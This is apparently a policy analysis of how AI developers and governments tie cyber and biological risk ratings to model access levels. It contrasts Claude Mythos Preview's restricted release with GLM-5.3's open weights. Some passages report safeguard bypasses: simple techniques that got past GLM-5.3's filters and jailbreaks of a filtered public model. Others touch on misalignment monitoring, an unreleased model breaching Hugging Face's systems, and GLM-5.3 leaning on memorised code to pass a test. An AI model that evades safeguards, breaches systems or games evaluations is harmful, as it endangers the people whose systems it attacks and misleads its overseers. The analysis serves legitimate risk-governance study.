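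Claude Mythos Preview's success in the simulated attack on a corporate network would have different consequences under each developer's policy. It is strong evidence that the model meets OpenAI's High threshold. Google would also need an estimate of the harm, and Anthropic's policy requires no action in response. Under Meta's rules, the result might not settle the rating because the simulated network had no active defenders, but it would be reason enough to hold the model back while Meta ran its own tests.

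The policies are closer on biological weapons. All four companies worry about a model that helps people with limited training produce a known agent, but their descriptions of those people vary. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate science degree, while OpenAI includes anyone with a basic relevant technical background and Google refers to people with low to medium resources. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google uses a world without generative AI. Models that help a great deal will cross all of these thresholds, so the wording matters most for borderline models, which developers also find hardest to rate.

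Common thresholds would remove some of the inconsistency. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that any company could exceed, and a shared way of measuring it. They think this is already feasible for automated AI research. An auditor would measure how fast AI is improving, establish the normal rate, and check whether a new model breaks the trend. This test already fits the language that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use. For cyber attacks, they think companies could agree on a threshold near OpenAI's High level. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Google or Anthropic.

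### A framework that starts from open weights

These four policies come mainly from companies whose strongest models are hosted. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, addresses open-weight models instead. In it, Tse and colleagues name four dimensions that a risk threshold should depend on when the developer will lose control of the model.

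| Dimension | What it covers | What public weights change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, under what rules and with what oversight | Anyone can run it for any purpose in any country |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, misaligned models and human error | Everyone from ordinary users to well-funded groups gets access at once |
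| Enabling capability | What the model can do without added safeguards, especially any ability an attack can't succeed without | Assessors must count what a well-resourced group could add by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders get the weights too |

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the four dimensions together, without a separate pass mark for each.

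The framework recommends lower risk thresholds for open weights because a company that hosts a model can turn some users away, while a developer that publishes the weights cannot. How much lower the threshold should be depends on which version the developer tested. The framework compares models as released. A developer that tests only that version needs a wide margin to allow for whatever fine-tuning might add. If the developer has already fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the score includes much of that danger, and a wide margin would count some of it twice. The developer still needs some margin for the larger number of users and for attack methods that appear later.

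Tse and colleagues also give reasons for allowing thresholds to rise. Outside researchers can find problems in an open model that its developer missed, and defenders can adapt the model to protect their own systems. Societies can also prepare, for example by screening DNA orders or patching software faster. Whether these measures lower overall risk depends on defenders keeping pace with the models and with the attackers who use them.

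Resilience is the hardest of the four dimensions to apply. Under the framework, the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but a developer can't publish weights for well-prepared countries only. If one country screens DNA orders and its neighbour doesn't, an attacker can download the model anywhere and order from the neighbour. For harms that cross borders, using the resilience of the least prepared places would be safer. Developers also estimate resilience themselves, and an optimistic estimate would justify publishing a more dangerous model.

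After rating a model, the developer puts it in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned to cause harm | Publishes the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices, and watches for reported harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and the platforms that distribute the model | Releases in stages, restricts downloads, gives access to vetted researchers and auditors, or hosts the model while deciding about the weights |
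| Red | The model crosses a red line, or unacceptable outcome, for a particular harm | Suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again |

The yellow zone differs most from ordinary practice. Tse and colleagues built their framework on a broader one, which handles yellow ratings for hosted models with identity checks, content filters and oversight of how customers use the model. None of these is dependable once the weights are public. A yellow rating is therefore mostly a reason to choose a different access level, as Z.ai did when it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. Restricted downloads are the weakest of the yellow options, because a single leak makes the weights public.

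Few developers have the evidence that a green rating requires. The rating covers versions that other people might make from the model, and most developers of open-weight models have not run the necessary worst-case tests. A strict reader would rate a capable but untested model yellow.

Changing a published model's rating from green to red also doesn't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Some early research could eventually give developers more control. One method trains a model so that selected abilities sit in separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the published version. Another would encrypt the weights so that they run only with authorisation. Researchers have shown the first only at small scale, and nobody has demonstrated the second on a frontier model.

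### One model at two access levels

Anthropic took the opposite approach in its release of 9 November 2026, keeping the weights and varying the safeguards. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cyber security and biology. Organisations in cyber security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic had used the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

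In a risk matrix, Fable and Mythos would be one model with two columns. Tests of the model's knowledge apply to both, but tests of filters apply to Fable and tests of vetting mainly to Mythos. If someone finds a reliable jailbreak for Fable, its rating moves towards that of Mythos without vetting, because both have the same underlying abilities. A jailbreak of a weaker public model would expose less capability.

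The biology row follows Anthropic's written policy closely. For models that reach the policy's lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, Anthropic promises filters for the public, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security for the weights. It carries out that promise through two products, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. To reach it, a model would have to substitute for world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only a few hundred. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the judgment but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

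The cyber row has no such basis in Anthropic's scaling policy, which has no cyber threshold even though cyber ability is one of the two main reasons for having two versions. Anthropic could probably loosen Fable's cyber filters without breaking any commitment in its table of thresholds, though it would have to report significant changes to safeguards described in its published risk reports. The company's practice here is stricter than its policy, which is good for current users but gives outsiders less to rely on if commercial pressure grows.

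Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, or if the company expects it to. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain from more computing power and better methods, the faster year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Its safety documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the company's overall progress and the documentation concerns one model.

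The finding has little effect on who can use Fable. The measures Anthropic attaches to this threshold include stronger security against theft, records of all critical AI development, systematic checks for misaligned behaviour, and reports reviewed by an outside expert. Nearly all of them concern the internal column, where the company uses AI to build its next models, so here too a capability threshold led mainly to closer supervision of the developer.

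Anthropic must get a full outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold, and the report's public version omits important information. But the threshold depends on the rate of progress, so the company might cross it even if none of its individual models does. In that case the duty might not apply, although the risk that motivated it would be just as real.

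### Proposals for explicit tiers

Several proposals would make the link between capability and access explicit. Guidance from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes companies and civil society groups, varies its recommended practices with both a model's capability and its type of release. The coalition has also listed who can act after an open release, including the companies that adapt a model, host it or build applications on it. This list is useful for the public-weights column, where most of the remaining controls belong to others rather than the developer.

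Toh and Jain's three-tier proposal would go further by having regulators assign the tiers and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations. This would leave companies far less discretion, but the scheme is hard to apply to Fable and Mythos. If the tier depends on the underlying model, both belong in the top tier, and Anthropic could not sell Fable to the public. If it depends on the model together with its safeguards, Fable might qualify for a lower tier, and the regulator would have to judge how well Anthropic's filters work. The second reading seems more sensible because the first gives developers no credit for good safeguards, but it requires the judgment that fixed tiers were supposed to avoid.

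The number of risk levels also matters. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* rated models low, medium, high or critical, and the second version kept only High and Critical. A commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concedes that the two lower levels triggered no action but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous a model was. Lower levels would also help in a matrix, because a model just below High might be acceptable through an API but too dangerous to publish, and a developer with only two thresholds has no label for that case. Google, by contrast, added its lower "tracked" levels in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks earlier.

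Explicit tiers would help outsiders most with the decisions that company policies leave to judgment. A customer or regulator could see in advance that, say, a High rating for biology rules out public weights. Under existing policies, they find out only when the company decides. But a wrong tier is slow to correct, and a rule written for one year's models may fit the next year's badly. Anthropic revised its policy four times between its February 2026 rewrite and July. As a compromise, companies could publish a default access level for each rating and explain any exceptions, which would preserve their flexibility.

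### Developers rate themselves

At all four companies, the risk is judged by people who work for the business that profits from the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy make the final decision about its risk reports. The board and a separate trust must also approve the decision when the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or a director who reports to them approves each model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also internal, and Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

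A developer that rates its own models can reach a convenient answer without lying by choosing easier tests, interpreting a borderline score generously, or revising the threshold. Anthropic changed its definitions for novel weapons and automated research in 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists both changes. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could take the old wording on automated research to mean either faster AI progress or more productive researchers. A clearer threshold is better, but a company that can revise a threshold while its own models approach it should expect suspicion.

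Vague duties are a related weakness. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the policy now depends on flexibility and on Anthropic making a "strong argument" for safety, so it relies on trust. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said in 2025 that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that safeguards work or worked out its response to Critical capabilities. This criticism proved partly right when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra and had to pause internal work that did not meet its strengthened controls. The framework led OpenAI to respond within a day, but the pause would have been unnecessary if the controls had been ready in advance.

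Companies sometimes act against their short-term interests, as with OpenAI's announcement about Astra. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Both companies had reputations to protect after incidents involving their models, so the delays don't prove that the policies would hold if caution cost much more.

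There is a practical case for letting developers do the first rating. They know the model best, can test versions that nobody else may see, and have the computing power. Anthropic also disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These small admissions are useful because an outsider would probably never have found the problems.

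Outside review improves on a developer's self-rating mainly when the reviewer sees evidence the public can't. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have accepted the rating for the wrong reason, without realizing that it might stop being true as the models improved.

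Under Anthropic's rules, a compulsory review may finish too late to affect a release decision. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and then has 30 days to comment, so the model may already be out by then. The developer can still act on the findings if it hosts the model, but a review of public weights has to finish before publication to make any difference, and a developer that wants a green rating should allow for that in its schedule. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

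## Two releases compared: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Two releases from 2026 are a good test of these frameworks because the models did about equally well on one demanding cyber evaluation, but their developers took opposite approaches to access. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted defenders. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 for anyone to download.

### Project Glasswing

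On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

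In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. An attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws, and Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, so it wanted defenders to find them first.

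Defenders had a shorter head start against attackers who could work with a supervised model than against those who needed an unsupervised one. Within weeks, the public could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest narrow tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, as Digital Today reported. But GPT-5.5 stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could filter requests and ban users. Attackers who wanted a comparable model without supervision had to wait until GLM-5.3 arrived, just under five months after Glasswing began. By then, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. This count overstates how much safer the software became, since a flaw remains dangerous until the maintainer fixes it and users install the fix.

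On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single group with three tiers of access. Security professionals can apply for these tiers, which cover newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1. Glasswing members move into the tier called Specialized Access.

### The two-week hold on GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, only selected partners and verified users could use the most sensitive functions, KrASIA reported. Baptista and Chen, in a wire report on the launch, list three protections: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, which is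 the only one of the three that comes with the weights.

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August under its own licence. Some companies that sell access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a threshold, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). DoNews' *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，支持商用与本地部署* (2026) puts the threshold at $10 billion a year. This clause has some value because GLM-5.3 is so large that most people will use it through a hosting company. Its 753 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, need ten H100 chips, which would cost about $250,000 at early 2025 prices. But the clause covers only the largest hosts, and it does not stop a criminal group from running the model on rented chips.

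The hold also didn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model in the same family. Z.ai released it around 26 August under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions on users (Global Times, *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*). Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to attack a system. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and $20.40 of computing. Holding back one model achieves less when a related model with some of the same abilities is already available.

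### How similar the models are

The main evidence that the two models are similar comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which presents Anthropic's analysis, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, chance alone could easily produce a gap that size, so this test can't show which model is better. It also can't show that they are equal at other parts of an attack, such as moving through a company's network.

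*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's other tests. On an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In another experiment, a researcher spent less than an hour supervising GLM-5.3 over the course of a day. The model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

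Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only hosted access, so it benefits if people conclude that powerful open-weight models are dangerous. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.3 strong. Its assessment, published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. CAISI combined several cyber benchmarks and estimated that the model trailed the US frontier by about four months. The US models in the comparison included some available only to vetted users, so GLM-5.3 may have been less than four months behind the best models an ordinary attacker could use. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on Epoch AI's own index.

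Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives a more detailed picture. The last column shows the best score among the other companies' models in Z.ai's comparison.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Share of 1,507 known flaws found | 84.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Working exploits in 869 tasks | 130 | 39 | 293 |
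| ExploitBench | Progress towards complete exploits, out of 100 | 54.4 | 24.4 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Its narrow lead on CyberGym is doubtful, because the runner-up was Claude Fable 5 with its filters on, and the filters may have passed some tasks to a weaker model. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so its scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's count of complete exploits. But they suggest that Mythos Preview, which was four months old by August, was easier to match than the best models of the time.

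Irregular tested GLM-5.3's published weights on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment with different scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times).

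Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had partly relied on code it remembered from training, which cutting off internet access doesn't prevent. Any score based on well-known code could therefore overstate how well a model would do against a company's private software. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this reliance on memory may not change the ranking much.

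The two models differ more in their safeguards than in their abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

### The cyber row at each stage

The ratings below are illustrative. They cover the cyber risk each stage adds, compared with the best model attackers could already run without supervision.

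| Stage | Access level | Cyber rating | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both models before launch | Internal use, plus a few partners for Mythos Preview | Low | Few users, provided the weights are secure and the model can't reach outside systems |
| Mythos Preview from 7 April | Trusted access | Low | About 50 known organisations, whose use Anthropic can monitor |
| Mythos models from 6 October | Trusted access in three tiers | Low-medium | More users to vet and more accounts to steal |
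| GLM-5.3 from 14 August, for security partners | Trusted access | Low | Selected partners in controlled settings |
| GLM-5.3 from 14 August, for other users | Safety-filtered public access | Medium | Many users, but Z.ai can block requests and close accounts |
| GLM-5.3 from 28 August | Public weights | High | Z.ai can no longer filter, monitor or withdraw the model |

IST's matrix would not show much of this. It would put Glasswing and Z.ai's public service in the same query API column, with a low-medium rating for malicious use, although Glasswing had about 50 known customers and Z.ai's service was open to the public. Under Anterola and colleagues' multipliers, which were guesses, public weights would be more than 400 times as harmful as trusted access for a model at Mythos Preview's level.

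If a developer accepted ratings up to medium, the matrix would have supported Anthropic's decision in April. It would not have supported a public release of Mythos Preview behind filters, because Anthropic said it still needed better safeguards and planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. The same rule would have allowed the hosted service for GLM-5.3 but not making the model available for download. In the zone scheme that Z.ai later helped write, the two-week hold fits a yellow rating, but publishing the weights requires a green one.

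On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 built more than three times as many working exploits as GLM-5.2 in the same time. This counts against a lower rating in the last row, although attackers already had good open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had scored 83.3% on CyberGym. The ability to build exploits matters more for the cyber row than the ability to find flaws, because defenders can fix many flaws without an exploit, while attackers can do little with a flaw until they have a working exploit. Judging the release by its ability to find flaws would therefore have understated the risk.

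### What assessors could have known in August

The evidence for rating the public weights as high was available before their release. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Its full assessment found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help build exploits, and CAISI warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's much higher scores on launch day, two weeks before it released the weights.

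GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had the starting point for a model several times better at building exploits. Few groups could match Z.ai's post-training, but a well-funded one might have achieved part of the improvement. An assessor who tested only the released version of GLM-5.2 would have rated its risk too low, and could make the same mistake with GLM-5.3.

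Z.ai itself seems to have been surprised. It wrote in its model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so the surprise must have been the speed of the improvement. This is a reason for developers planning an open release to run cyber tests during training, while they can still change course.

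Nobody could have known in April how long Glasswing's head start would last. AISI's July estimate implied that an open-weight model might match Mythos Preview between August and November. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on one test at the early end of that range, but hasn't clearly matched it on others. Assessors also couldn't have known how many of the flaws Glasswing members found would still be unpatched when the weights came out, but an estimate would have been a good basis for deciding how long to wait.

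### Two readings of the release

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Tse and colleagues use the same release to illustrate how developers can choose between release channels. In their account, security partners evaluated the model first, wider access and the API followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Both accounts can be accurate, since Fasano and colleagues assessed the result of the release and Tse and colleagues assessed the procedure.

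The procedure has its own weaknesses. Z.ai announced the length of the hold on launch day and published the weights exactly 14 days later. A bad finding might have delayed them, but outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai was prepared to wait. Two weeks is also a short time to fix software, since security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing its details. Z.ai also co-wrote the framework that praises its release.

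Still, Z.ai did more than most developers of open-weight models. It warned the public about a specific danger, gave defenders early access and accepted a small delay that its competitors could have exploited. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic continue to require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models. A hold of fixed length makes sense if defenders can do something useful in that time, but it only postpones the danger if that danger comes from what people can do with the weights for years afterwards.

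### The defenders' case

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the way Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, without depending on a few companies that keep their models closed. Anthropic did let open-source maintainers apply for access, but Mythos Preview is much more expensive. Once the free credits ran out, it would cost Glasswing members $125 per million output tokens. Global Times gives the price of GLM-5.3-Flash as $0.50, about a tenth of GLM-5.3's, which would put GLM-5.3 at about $5. A small software project or a small criminal group could afford GLM-5.3 but probably not Mythos Preview.

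Z.ai also reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. These are the company's own figures, and raw counts from automated searches can shrink sharply when people check them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which 759 program crashes yielded nine confirmed new flaws. Z.ai's total may already exclude false alarms, but a count of the flaws that maintainers have confirmed and fixed would be more useful.

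Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models when responding to the breach of its systems by an unreleased OpenAI model. A team investigating an attack has to examine malicious code and confidential logs. A hosted model's filters may block the code, and the team may not want to send the logs to another company. It also can't wait in the middle of an incident for its application for trusted access to be approved. Hugging Face has an interest in open models because it distributes them, but these advantages are real. Its experience shows that defenders benefit from having some capable open-weight model available, but not that each stronger model should be public.

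The July 2026 letter against restricting open weights has the same limit. Dozens of companies signed it weeks before Z.ai disclosed GLM-5.3's cyber scores, so it isn't evidence that they would have approved of that release. The letter also concerned what governments should forbid, and a developer can oppose a ban while deciding to keep a particular model's weights private. Anthropic, which didn't sign, responded to GLM-5.3 by asking governments to test sufficiently capable models independently and asking developers to put safeguards on them. It also wants defenders to have access to strong models. The remaining disagreement is over what should happen if a model does badly on such a test and its developer wants to publish it anyway.

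Some people worry less about the most advanced abilities than about private use of fairly good ones. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that a private AI agent could help with many tasks at once. On this view, the most important event was Z.ai publishing GLM-5.2 in June, and even then the public-weights column deserved more attention than Mythos Preview's test scores. This is a good argument for rating ordinary cybercrime and sophisticated attacks in separate rows, since a model far below the frontier might already be dangerous in the first and harmless in the second.

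### Whether anyone can trace attacks to either release

By 6 October, more than five weeks after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed this out, and *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that he thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence for his view, because a sudden wave of attacks by newly equipped criminals would have been hard to miss. But five weeks is a short time for attackers to adopt a new tool, victims to notice and investigators to publish their findings.

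Later public reports of AI-assisted attacks can't be traced to either release, because an exploit doesn't usually show which model wrote it and an attacker may use several. Anthropic could search its own records if it suspected a Glasswing member or a stolen account of misusing Mythos Preview, but there is no central record of who used GLM-5.3. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads in one month, but a download count doesn't show who ran the model or why, and other developers had published modified versions within days of its launch.

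The lack of a proven link is therefore much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3 than it would be about a hosted model. Better evidence could come from computers that police seize, leaked conversations between criminals, or the logs of companies that host GLM-5.3. Finding nothing in several such sources after a year or so would be a good reason to lower the rating.

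## How governments and regulators relate risk to access

The United States, the European Union, China, California and New York all have laws or official guidance on powerful AI models. Several treat open weights differently from hosted models, but none uses a table of harms and access levels like IST's.

| Authority | Does access change the rating? | What follows from a rating | What the law requires now |
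| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal government | Open-weight models are exempt from the voluntary tests | Up to 30 days of government access, then early release to trusted partners | No test or approval before release |
| European Union | Open licences bring lighter duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | All of these, with fines possible since August 2026 |
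| California | No, but developers must also assess internal use | The developer follows its own published framework | Frameworks, release reports and incident reports |
| New York | No | Much the same as in California | Similar duties from January 2027 |
| China | Not directly, though the scale of use counts | Recommended precautions | Rules for public AI services inside China, open or closed |

### American advice in 2024 and 2025

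In 2023 an executive order from President Biden told the Commerce Department to study powerful models whose weights anyone can obtain. The resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), groups the effects of open weights under public safety, geopolitics, society and well-being, and competition, innovation and research. Each heading covers both benefits and risks, so public safety includes help for attackers and research that helps defenders. A further chapter deals with uncertainty about future models. NTIA looked for marginal risks and benefits, in effect using a matrix with two columns, one for widely available weights and one for everything else. But it recognised that a developer can be open at one stage and closed at another, for example by publishing a base model and selling a closed product built on it.

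NTIA considered restricting model weights, monitoring the field while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, and in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* it advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time" because there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and then act, if necessary by limiting the availability of weights.

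NTIA acknowledged the weakness of this plan, which is that evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after a model with the dangerous ability already exists. Closed models can give some warning because they usually reach a given ability first, but the warning is short. Less than five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Z.ai's release of the GLM-5.3 weights, and in that time a government following NTIA's plan would have had to run its tests, reach a decision and find a legal power to enforce it.

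*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) is draft guidance for developers from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It is the second public draft, revised after comments from more than 70 experts, and has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. NIST describes it as voluntary best practices. In it, NIST asks developers to judge misuse risk against what existing tools already allow, and to take the method of release into account. The draft doesn't set a risk rating above which weights must stay private, so a developer of open models can follow it fully and still decide for itself how much risk is too much.

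### Federal testing in 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out the current federal approach. It tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to set a threshold for "covered frontier models" using classified tests of cyber ability. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This arrangement, in which a high rating leads to trusted access first, is the nearest the federal government comes to a release rule, but it covers only the cyber row of a risk matrix. The order also states that nothing in the section setting out the arrangement authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

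The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by early August but hasn't made it public. Companies don't have to publish their results or say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger a review. Export rules for encryption have long stated the key length that requires a licence, while the government's assessment methods stay secret. Public thresholds would also let outsiders check whether a company had avoided a required review.

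Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the policy. They noted that open models didn't yet match the best American ones, but that is a poor reason for the exemption. A weak model would fall below the NSA's threshold anyway, so the exemption matters only for open-weight models strong enough to cross it, which most need testing before release.

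The administration's other reason is economic. It supports open-weight models because they give startups a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. But a voluntary test of the few strongest models would barely affect most startups. CAISI can also test open-weight models without permission, as it did with GLM-5.3, but only after the weights are released.

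In September the White House added a one-page voluntary accord, signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its main commitments as safety policies, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Much of the accord concerns monitoring models during training and deployment. These monitoring commitments matter a lot for internal use and hosted access but very little for models that people run on their own computers.

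### Export controls on access

The only binding federal restriction on access to particular models in 2026 was the order of 12 June, which applied to hosted models and led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and the other over exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

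Both legal grounds were weak. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person in the world. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the order named the models but did not identify any controlled information they would give users. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

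On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, so for a few days the government decided who belonged in the trusted-access column. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June after a review with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the wider arrangement a de facto licensing system. That description fits the events of June better than the text of the executive order, but a company whose products were unavailable for 19 days may not see later requests as entirely voluntary.

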